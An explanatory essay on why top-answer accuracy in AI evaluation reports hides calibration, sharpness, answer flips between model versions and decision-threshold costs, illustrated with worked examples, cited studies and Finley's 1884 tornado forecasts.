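# Why Top-Answer Accuracy Misrepresents Probabilistic AI Outputs in Evaluation Reports

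## What a model's probabilities say and what a right-or-wrong score records

Many AI systems respond to a question with a probabilistic output, a set of probabilities over several possible answers or outcomes. An image classifier may give 70% to "wolf" and 30% to "dog", and a language model taking a multiple-choice test gives some probability to each option. Evaluators test such systems on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers, and publish the results in a report. The main figure in most of these reports is accuracy, the share of questions on which the system's most probable answer was right. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, call accuracy under a single prompt the dominant way to benchmark language models. Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it discards everything about the probabilities except which one was largest.

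*What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, a 2007 public explanation from the US National Weather Service, defines a 30% chance of rain as a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a particular point over a particular period, typically twelve hours. Rain will either fall there or not, but Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that the difference between predictions such as 0.6 and 0.9 appears in large groups of events: about 60 of 100 events with a prediction of 0.6 should happen, and about 90 of 100 with a prediction of 0.9.

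The probability also matters on a single day, because people act on it. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day causes 0.1 units of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes 0.9. If p is the chance of rain, the average annoyance is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so taking it is better whenever p is above 10%. At 30%, the averages are 0.07 and 0.27, so this person should take the umbrella even though the day will most likely be dry. Someone who was told only the most likely outcome, "no rain", would leave it at home.

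A four-option exam question works the same way. One common method is to measure the probability that a language model gives to each of the continuations "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the most probable one as its answer, as *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes for MMLU, a 14,042-question test. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, instead asked models to write down a probability for each option, but they also counted a response as correct if the right option had the highest probability. Suppose one model gives 40% to A, 35% to B, 15% to C and 10% to D, and a second gives 97% to A and 1% to each of the others. Both get full marks if A is right and zero if B is right, even though the first model gave B a probability of 35% and the second gave it 1%.

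### Accuracy, calibration and sharpness

*Argmax accuracy*, or top-answer accuracy, is the share of questions on which the option with the highest probability is correct. It depends only on which option is most likely, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, so raising an answer's probability from 51% to 99% on a yes/no question does not change the score. Raising it from 49.99% to 50.01% flips the answer and shifts accuracy by 1/N on a test of N questions. This jump is one of the main complaints in the essay *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*.

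*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: claims made at 80% are true 80% of the time. Höltgen writes the condition for a finite set of predictions as

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

where each p is a prediction and each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In other words, the probabilities add up to the number of events. A stricter and more common version asks for agreement separately at each level of stated probability, so that the 60% claims come true 60% of the time and the 90% claims 90% of the time. Language models often fall short of it. Michael and colleagues tested eleven of them, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average confidence of 88% in the favoured answer, which was right 79% of the time. Valdenegro-Toro regards overconfidence as the worst case of miscalibration because it gives users a false sense of security.

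Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, as Gopalan and Hu note of any such average predictor, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day for a picnic. They lack *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the probabilities are, whatever the outcome. On a yes/no question, 95% is sharper than 60%.

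Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, defined calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. They simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of several imaginary forecasters, including an ideal one who knew the current state of the atmosphere and one who issued the same long-run distribution every time. A standard graphical check of calibration gave essentially the same result for both. They therefore proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration. The calibration constraint matters because anyone can be sharp by claiming to be certain. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) restates this aim and adds that methods for assessing calibration have been discussed more widely than methods for assessing sharpness.

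A user needs all three properties. Accuracy shows whether the top answers are right often enough to be useful. Without calibration, the user can't safely act on the probability attached to an answer. Calibrated probabilities that are all close to the average are safe to act on, but they give the user little help in telling a reliable answer from an unreliable one.

### Three models with the same accuracy

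Take ten yes/no questions and three models, each with its top answer right on eight of the ten.

| Model | Probability given to the top answer | Top answers right | Argmax accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten questions | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| B | 99% on all ten questions | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| C | 100% on five questions, 60% on the other five | 5 of 5 and 3 of 5 | 80% |

Ten questions would be far too few to establish a real model's calibration, so it helps to think of each as a hundred questions of the same kind.

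Model A is calibrated, and so is model C at both of its confidence levels. A can give 80% to a question on which C gives 100% without either being miscalibrated, because the two models group the questions differently and each is right on average within its own groups. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about two calibrated forecasters who give 60% and 30% for the same day. Model B is the sharpest of the three and the only one that is miscalibrated, since its probabilities add up to 9.9 right answers and it got eight.

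A and C have the same average confidence, as any two calibrated models with equal accuracy must. C is still sharper on the usual measures of spread, such as variance or entropy, because its certainty on half the questions reduces uncertainty more than its drop to 60% on the other half increases it.

Now give the ten answers to someone who has to use them and can check any of them by hand. A check takes five minutes and always catches an error. An error that slips through costs fifty minutes. Checking pays when the chance of error times fifty exceeds five, which is to say when the confidence is below 90%. A user who takes the stated probabilities at face value gets these results:

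| Model | Answers checked | Errors that slip through | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 50 minutes |
| B | 0 | 2 | 100 minutes |
| C | 5 | 0 | 25 minutes |

B's user expected to lose about five minutes in total (ten answers, each with a 1% chance of wasting fifty minutes) but lost a hundred. A's user checked every answer, as would someone who knew only the model's published accuracy of 80%.

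A user who also reads B's accuracy figure can correct its 99% to 80% and treat B as if it were A, but B will still be less informative than C. Suppose there is only time for five checks. With C, the user would check the five answers at 60%, which contain both errors. With A or a corrected B, all the answers have the same probability, so the user has no reason to choose any particular five. Checking five at random will catch one of the two errors on average, and both only two times in nine. Höltgen describes this as a general limit of calibration, from which a user can learn how many events in a set will occur but not which ones.

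People often use confidence to sort answers this way. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending difficult questions to a stronger model, declining to answer and asking for human review. It argues that a model that gives a wrong answer may still be useful if its confidence is low, but can do active harm if its confidence is high. Formulas that grade the whole forecast, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores, do separate A, B and C.

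Real models with the same accuracy also differ in this way, though less neatly than in the example. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers 2,500 very hard questions, the models in second and third place in November 2026 had accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44%, a statistical tie. Their calibration errors, which measure the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, were 20 and 51 percentage points. A model with that accuracy would get an error of about 51 points by claiming 97% confidence on every question, so the third-place model may well behave like model B.

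Michael and colleagues found something similar in their own test. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked them to guess the age of death and give the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years of the truth. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, while their average confidence ranged from 50% to 80%. Each guess was scored by its probability of success according to US actuarial tables, rather than marked right or wrong, so the score is not quite argmax accuracy. If anything, this makes the comparison cleaner, because luck in the outcomes doesn't affect the score.

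A third case calls for more caution, because which model is better calibrated depends on how confidence is measured. On a ten-option test, Karmakar and Chatterjee measured accuracies of 27.5% and 25.9% for two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Calibration error, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters, was much lower for Mistral (0.125) than for Qwen (0.315). When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence in words or numbers, both errors were far larger and the order reversed, with 0.707 for Mistral and 0.673 for Qwen.

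Differences like the one between C and A are harder to find in published tables, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues give a limited example. On their four-option questions, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence covered the full range and clearly tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's responses had confidence either near 25%, the level of a blind guess, or between 80% and 100%. Opus's confidence would be much more useful to a reviewer deciding what to check.

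### What "misrepresents" means

A, B and C are all 80% accurate, but readers can infer too much from that figure. An 80% chance of being right is a fair estimate for any given answer from A, but it is wrong for every answer from C. Equal accuracy also doesn't make two models interchangeable, as the fifty, hundred and twenty-five minutes above show. Nor does a high share of right answers mean that a model's confidence is mostly trustworthy. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a set of artificial tasks with exactly known probabilities, starts from the premise that accuracy alone carries no information about whether a model's reported confidence matches the true uncertainty of the task.

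Accuracy can mislead even when the only question is which model is better. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* simulates 400 people whose age and sex both strongly affect an outcome. A model that ignored sex classified the highest proportion of them correctly, so a reader choosing by accuracy would have dropped a real predictor.

Evaluators often know about the problem. Scale Labs, for example, ranks models by accuracy and stresses the importance of calibration error on the same page, but most readers will remember the ranking.

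Accuracy figures can also be unreliable because of how evaluators write their prompts, which is a serious but separate problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the task instruction away from the text it applied to cut one small model's accuracy at sorting news stories from 74.7% to 27.6%. A score that used all of the model's probabilities would have the same problem if it were based on the same prompts.

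For some uses, accuracy is enough. If a user must accept every top answer without checking it, and loses the same amount from every error, then A, B and C are equally useful. An example is a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

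## How probabilities are obtained from a model and reduced to an accuracy figure

In the example of models A, B and C, the probabilities were given. With a real language model, an evaluator has to obtain them, usually by reading the likelihoods the model computes as it writes, asking it to state its confidence, or asking the same question many times and counting the answers. These methods can give different confidence levels and even different top answers. Turning the probabilities into an accuracy figure takes a few short steps, most of which discard information.

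### Three sources of probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Before each token, a single pass through the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a four-option question, as in the MMLU method described earlier, an evaluator can read off the probabilities of the four letters before the model writes anything. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale these four probabilities to add up to one and use the largest as the model's confidence.

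A *token likelihood* of this kind measures how likely the model is to write a particular letter next. If the model answers straight away, this is the probability of its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and Karmakar and Chatterjee caution that the probability of the first token then does not measure the probability of the final answer. Likelihoods are also harder to interpret for open-ended questions, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways and a high average likelihood may only show that the wording is fluent. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options from their questions, token likelihoods became slightly worse calibrated than hedging phrases such as "probably".

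Likelihoods are also often unavailable through the commercial interfaces to leading models, as Terranova and colleagues note. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) report the same of most closed models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, a study of whether models prefer famous names among the answer options. They could measure this preference in GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the final answers alone, but their method for correcting it needs the option probabilities, so it can't be used with most closed models.

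An evaluator can get *stated confidence* from any model that can follow a request to give a number or choose a phrase from a list. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The reply is generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the likelihoods. It also tends to be coarse. Terranova and colleagues found that models favoured multiples of five. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, collected 960 stated probabilities from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. Phrases that a model chooses freely are also open to interpretation. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers what range of confidence a hedged answer conveyed, the average range was 23 percentage points wide.

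*Answer frequency* is the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer. Terranova and colleagues asked each question ten times, so a model that answered "B" seven times had a confidence of 70%. This works for closed models and for models that reason before answering, because it uses only the final answers. However, it takes ten times as many runs, and the measurement is still rather imprecise. A model with a 70% chance of answering "B" will do so five times or fewer in about 15% of batches of ten. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 1, and with one-letter answers, the frequency estimates the token likelihood. Lower temperatures raise the frequency of the most likely answer above its token likelihood.

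### How far the sources disagree

Terranova and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, using 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Token likelihoods were the best calibrated overall, followed by answer frequency, hedging phrases and stated percentages. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, generally worsened the calibration of likelihoods and frequencies but improved that of stated confidence.

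That ranking probably doesn't hold everywhere. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about stated confidence and token likelihoods, and reports that the method of comparison can change which one appears better, even for the same answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence.

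On individual questions, a model's stated confidence can be only very weakly related to how likely it was to write the answer. In an experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the likelihoods of the answer tokens explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence (a correlation of 0.23).

The model's top answer can also depend on how the evaluator asks for it. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared a prompt for token likelihoods with a prompt for stated confidence on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages. The two prompts led to the same option on 73% of the questions and different options on the other 27%, so the same model could have two different argmax accuracies.

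### Stated beliefs, choices and the rules of probability

If a model's stated probability summarises the information it has, its decisions should be consistent with that probability. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four medical diagnosis tasks. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

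If the stated probability contains everything relevant that the model has picked up about the patient, then among patients who received the same probability, the model's decision should give no further clue to who is ill. Yamin and colleagues tested this on four models and four tasks, and in all 16 combinations the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities had left out.

The gap varied a lot. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The improvement was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 combinations. Decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, Llama on childhood fever. Stated probabilities were therefore an incomplete but useful guide to behaviour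 for the stronger models.

A model's probabilities should also be consistent with one another. If two outcomes can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens should equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5, about the next day's return on a stock. Each question concerned a range of returns or a combination of ranges, and was asked in a fresh session. In one set of answers, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833. Anyone able to bet at those odds could bet on each range separately, bet against the combined range, and profit whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and the guaranteed profit per unit staked measures how inconsistent the probabilities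 are.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. The models' Brier scores, which measure how far the forecasts were from what happened, differed far less (0.197 to 0.216), although the more consistent models tended to have better scores. Consistency also depended heavily on the prompt. Even mentioning to GPT-OSS-120B that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its probabilities less consistent, while asking it about all fourteen events at once removed nearly all of the inconsistency.

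Li and colleagues found that the consistency of probabilities also depends on their source. They took 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to one. With Qwen3.8-27B's token likelihoods, the sum differed from one by 0.293 on average and was usually too low. In 196 of the 480 pairs of questions, the model favoured "no" for both. With stated probabilities, the average difference was 0.122, and the sum tended to be too high. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, had the smallest average difference, 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels still added up to 1.14 on average when each label was asked about separately.

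Two methods gave errors in opposite directions for the same model, so at least part of the inconsistency must come from the method. It is therefore safer to refer to the probabilities obtained by a particular procedure than to *the* model's probabilities.

### From likelihoods to an accuracy figure

On a standard multiple-choice test, the calculation starts from token likelihoods and has five steps. For a question with options A to D:

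1. Find the log-likelihood of each option k, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model continues the prompt with that option: ℓ(k) = log p(k). If an option is several tokens long, add up the logarithms for its tokens.
2. Exponentiate to get back to a probability: p(k) = exp(ℓ(k)).
3. Renormalise over the listed options, so that they add up to one: q(k) = p(k) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)].
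4. Take the argmax, which is the option with the largest q(k), as the model's answer. Score it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
5. Average the scores over all N questions: accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N, where each s is the score on one question.

Here is one question put to three imaginary models. C and D have about the same probabilities as B in each case.

| Step | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
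|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of A | −2.04 | −0.14 | −4.64 |
| Log-likelihood of B | −2.08 | −4.71 | −9.21 |
| Probability of A | 0.130 | 0.873 | 0.0097 |
| Probability of B | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Total for all four options | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Renormalised probability of A | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Renormalised probability of B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score if A is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
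| Score if B is correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exponentiation loses no information, because taking the logarithm reverses it. Renormalisation makes Q and R look identical, even though R gave 99% of its probability to text other than the four letters. R might have been about to start a sentence, or it might not have recognised the format. Real models also give some probability to text outside the permitted answers, though less than R did. Li and colleagues recorded the total probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to the permitted answers before renormalising. The median total was about 0.97 for yes/no questions about single labels and their negations, but the total was below 0.8 for nearly 30% of the questions that joined two labels with "or".

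The argmax step then makes P look the same as Q and R, even though P is close to guessing and moving 0.6 of a percentage point from A to B would change its answer. The step also hides how confident the model was in a wrong answer. On one question in Abdallah and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, with a probability of 0.276. This is barely above the 0.25 of a random guess among four options, but the answer scored zero, the same as a confident error.

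Many evaluations don't use likelihoods. They let the model write an answer and compare it with the key. If the model always writes its most likely token, the result for one-letter answers is close to that of the argmax procedure. If it samples at random, a question it gets right 60% of the time will score 1 on some runs and 0 on others, so a single run adds noise. The recorded confidence can also belong to a different answer from the one being graded. Karmakar and Chatterjee point out that their code defined the model's prediction in two different ways, using one rule to find the letter whose confidence it recorded and another to judge whether the response was correct.

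### Measuring the loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how these steps affect the relationship between a model's scores and the computing power used to train it. Developers would like to use this relationship to predict how well a model will do on a test before they pay to train it. Average log-likelihoods on ordinary text improve quite predictably as training uses more computing power, but scores on particular tests are much harder to predict.

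The researchers used five families of models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Models within a family differed in size, amount of training, or both. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the compute used to train each model and the model's score. They repeated this for the score at each stage of the calculation, from the log-likelihood of the correct option to accuracy.

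On ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the log-likelihood stage. Exponentiation did not change these correlations because they compared ranks. After renormalisation the share fell to about 40%, and it fell further when the researchers took the argmax and scored the answer as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The order of the stages from most to least predictable held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the researchers checked.

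Whether a model's top answer is correct also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It is scored as right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, at 0.2 per wrong option, but as wrong if the 0.6 all goes to one of them. The probability of the correct option determines the score by itself only when it is above 0.5 (always right) or below 0.25 (always wrong). Between those values, predicting accuracy also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues found could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct one. They also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because the score responds to them non-linearly.

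On ARC Challenge, the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, although it uses the probabilities of all the options and does not jump when the most probable option changes. It is calculated from the renormalised probabilities, so it cannot recover the predictability lost in renormalisation, the step with the largest measured fall. Switching to it from the renormalised probability of the correct option caused little further loss.

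The study therefore only partly supports the case against accuracy. Argmax made the problem worse, but most of it would have remained in a report that published every renormalised probability. The figures of 90% and 40% describe how closely scores follow compute, not how much information a user loses, and they come from models with up to 13 billion parameters that are now several generations old. Someone choosing between four listed answers needs the relative probabilities of those answers, which renormalisation provides. The finding matters most for forecasts of what larger models will be able to do, including claims that abilities appear suddenly.

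### Equal accuracy, different answers

The final step, averaging, hides which questions a model got right. This matters when a developer replaces one version of a model with another and reports that accuracy has not changed. Let B be the number of answers that went from wrong to right, H the number that went from right to wrong, and W the number that went from one wrong option to another. Then, on a test of N questions,

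change in accuracy = (B − H) / N

share of answers changed = (B + H + W) / N

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why the two figures measure different things. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) gives a small example from tests on legal documents. When the researchers changed the form of the request, Qwen-3.5-4B corrected four answers, got four previously correct ones wrong and swapped one wrong label for another. It scored 68 out of 90 both times, although a tenth of its answers had changed.

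*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) examines the same effect in compressed models. Developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and then show that accuracy has barely changed. Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes with the original models on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points, but in all but one scheme many answers flipped between right and wrong, up to 13.6% in some cases. The count excludes changes from one wrong option to another, which would have raised it by a further 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

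The gains and losses nearly balance, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because compression changes wrong answers more often than right ones. It shifts all the probabilities slightly, and a small shift is more likely to change the answer when the gap between the two most probable options is small. Dutta and colleagues found that for Llama 2 70B on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the original model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

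Suppose the original model answered 60% of the questions correctly. The compressed version would lose 3 points of accuracy from right answers that changed. It would also change wrong answers on 5.3% of the questions, and if a third of those landed on the correct option by chance, it would regain 1.8 points. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, even though more than 8% of the answers had changed. In practice, the researchers found that more than a third usually land on the correct option, which brings the two models' accuracy figures even closer.

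Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the model's job closely resembles the test. But on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, they found that compressed models with many flips wrote significantly worse responses than the originals, even though their multiple-choice accuracy was similar.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) reports the same pattern in 8-bit and 6-bit copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The copies scored 49.5% and 49.8% on 8,398 multiple-choice questions but gave different answers to 15.8% of them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examines individual tokens rather than test answers, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average amount of probability that had moved between tokens (the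 median ratio was 1.05), so if 5% of the probability moved, roughly 5% of the top choices changed. A report could therefore give readers a fair idea of how differently a compressed model will behave by publishing how far its probabilities moved, which a comparison of accuracies does not reveal.

Updates meant to improve a model can make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate such changes from random variation by asking every question ten times. Accuracy on 2,000 questions rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, from 44.9% to 47.7%. Counting only changes too large to explain by sampling noise, the newer model did better on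 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, which the overall score doesn't show.

These counts call for some caution. Cacioli's test, which shuffled the version labels at random, found more Qwen improvements than chance would explain, but not more deteriorations. For a second pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, the paper reports that 21% of questions changed while accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but its other figures imply that about 30% changed.

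For the Llama pair, Cacioli also checked how well the usual method would have detected the changes. That method generates one answer per question, choosing the most likely token at each step. It missed 42% of the changes because the chance of a right answer had shifted without changing the top answer. A quarter of the changes it did flag were within the noise.

Option probabilities can help show which answers are likely to be wrong. Khan and T tested whether disagreement between copies of Qwen3-0.6B could warn a user of a wrong answer. They compared it with entropy, which needs only one copy and is higher when the option probabilities are more even. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, entropy was higher for the wrong one 68.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the best measure of disagreement. Running a second copy added almost nothing to what the first copy's probabilities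 already showed, and the argmax step discards those probabilities.

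## Accuracy as performance at a single decision threshold

On a yes/no question, the most probable answer is "yes" when its probability is above 50% and "no" when it is below. Argmax accuracy therefore measures how often a user would be right if they acted on a "yes" only above 50%. Many people have good reason to use a different threshold. The umbrella carrier in the earlier example acted at 10%. Many surgeons do the same when they use ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that experts often recommend a 10% threshold for this choice, and that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

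### The cost of acting on a probability

Suppose a user has to decide whether to act against a possible event, such as a storm or a cancer. Acting when the event doesn't happen is a *false alarm*, and failing to act when it does is a *miss*. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so it does no harm to scale them to add up to one. If the event has probability p, the two averages from the umbrella example become

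average cost of acting = c × (1 − p)

average cost of not acting = (1 − c) × p

Acting does less expected harm when c × (1 − p) is less than (1 − c) × p, which simplifies to p > c. The harm of a false alarm, c, is therefore also the user's *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is better. At a threshold of 10%, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. For ADNEX, this means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a patient with cancer.

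In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace this model to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. They measure *regret*, or how much more a user loses through their decisions than they would have with perfect foresight. In the earlier example, checking a model's answer took five minutes and an undetected error lost the user fifty. An unnecessary check therefore adds five minutes of regret. An undetected error adds forty-five, because even with perfect foresight the user would have spent five minutes on the check. Dividing both by fifty gives 0.1 and 0.9, so c is 0.1. Over the ten questions, the regret was 40 minutes with model A, 90 with B and 15 with C.

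For a user who acts whenever the model's probability exceeds c, let F be the share of all questions that end in a false alarm and M the share that end in a miss. The average regret per question is

R(c) = c × F + (1 − c) × M

At c = 1/2 this becomes (F + M) / 2. Every wrong answer is either a false alarm or a miss, so F + M is the error rate, or 1 − accuracy. Rearranging gives

accuracy = 1 − 2 × R(1/2)

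For yes/no questions, accuracy measures how well a model serves a user who acts when the probability of "yes" is above 50%, because both kinds of error are equally harmful to them. For multiple-choice questions, it measures how well the model serves a user who must pick one option and for whom every wrong choice is equally harmful.

### A more accurate model that is worse to use

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, describe a decision in which one error is much worse than the other. A surgeon must decide whether to remove a patient's lymph nodes in case a cancer has spread to them. Removal is relatively harmless, but missing a spread leads to the cancer returning. Suppose the cancer has spread in 20% of patients and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so c is 0.05.

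Of the two available tests, one detects 50% of cancers that have spread and correctly clears 95% of patients whose cancer has not. The other detects 95% of cancers that have spread and correctly clears 50% of the remaining patients. Each test becomes a calibrated probabilistic model if it reports, for each result, the share of patients with that result whose cancer has spread. The figures below are for 1,000 patients.

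| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results among 200 patients with a spread | 100 | 190 |
| Positive results among 800 patients without | 40 | 400 |
| Probability of a spread after a positive result | 71% | 32% |
| Probability of a spread after a negative result | 12% | 2% |
| Argmax accuracy | 86% | 80% |
| Patients treated at a 5% threshold | 1,000 | 590 |
| False alarms | 800 | 400 |
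| Misses | 0 | 10 |
| Total regret at c = 0.05 | 40 | 29.5 |

The sensitive test's top answer is "no spread" for every patient, so its accuracy is no higher than giving that answer without a test. But only the sensitive test helps this surgeon. Even a negative result on the specific test leaves a 12% chance of spread, so the surgeon would still have to treat everyone. The sensitive test spares 410 patients the operation, with ten misses. Following the specific test's top answers instead would lead to 40 false alarms and 100 misses, for a total regret of 97, more than twice the regret from operating on everyone without a test.

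### Finley's tornado forecasts

Accuracy is especially misleading for rare events. In the classic case, from 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps regularly forecast whether conditions were favourable for tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results for March to May.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
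| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* describes the same mistake in machine learning, with a model that was 97% accurate on data where 98% of cases had the same outcome.

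Under the cost model, Finley's forecasts were better than both never warning and always warning for anyone with a threshold c between about 0.9% and 28%. The upper limit comes from the comparison with never warning. The forecasts prevented 28 misses but caused 72 false alarms, which is worthwhile if 72c is less than 28(1 − c). The lower limit comes from the comparison with always warning. At c = 0.05, the total regret is about 25 with Finley's forecasts, 48 with no warnings and 138 with a permanent warning.

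A forecaster with Finley's information could have given a 28% chance of a tornado on the hundred occasions when Finley forecast one, and just under 1% on the rest. "No tornado" would then always have been the most likely outcome, so the argmax accuracy would have been 98.2%, the same as for a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" without any information.

Gilbert proposed a measure that subtracts the successes expected by chance, and Finley scored 0.216 on it. The logician C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions when he had wrongly forecast one, which gives 0.523. Peirce also published a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the value of weather forecasts.

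### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is enough, as in the earlier exam example, for someone who must accept every top answer and loses the same amount from any error. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) extends this defence to users whose losses differ. Many systems show people only a "yes" or "no", using a threshold the developer fixed in advance. F and M are then the same for every user, and the average regret depends only on the average value of c. If that average is 1/2, the average regret is half the error rate, even if hardly any individual user loses equally from both kinds of error. Accuracy can therefore be a fair measure for a product that shows only answers, as long as the losses from its errors balance out across users. The defence is weaker for a product that shows probabilities, because users can apply their own thresholds.

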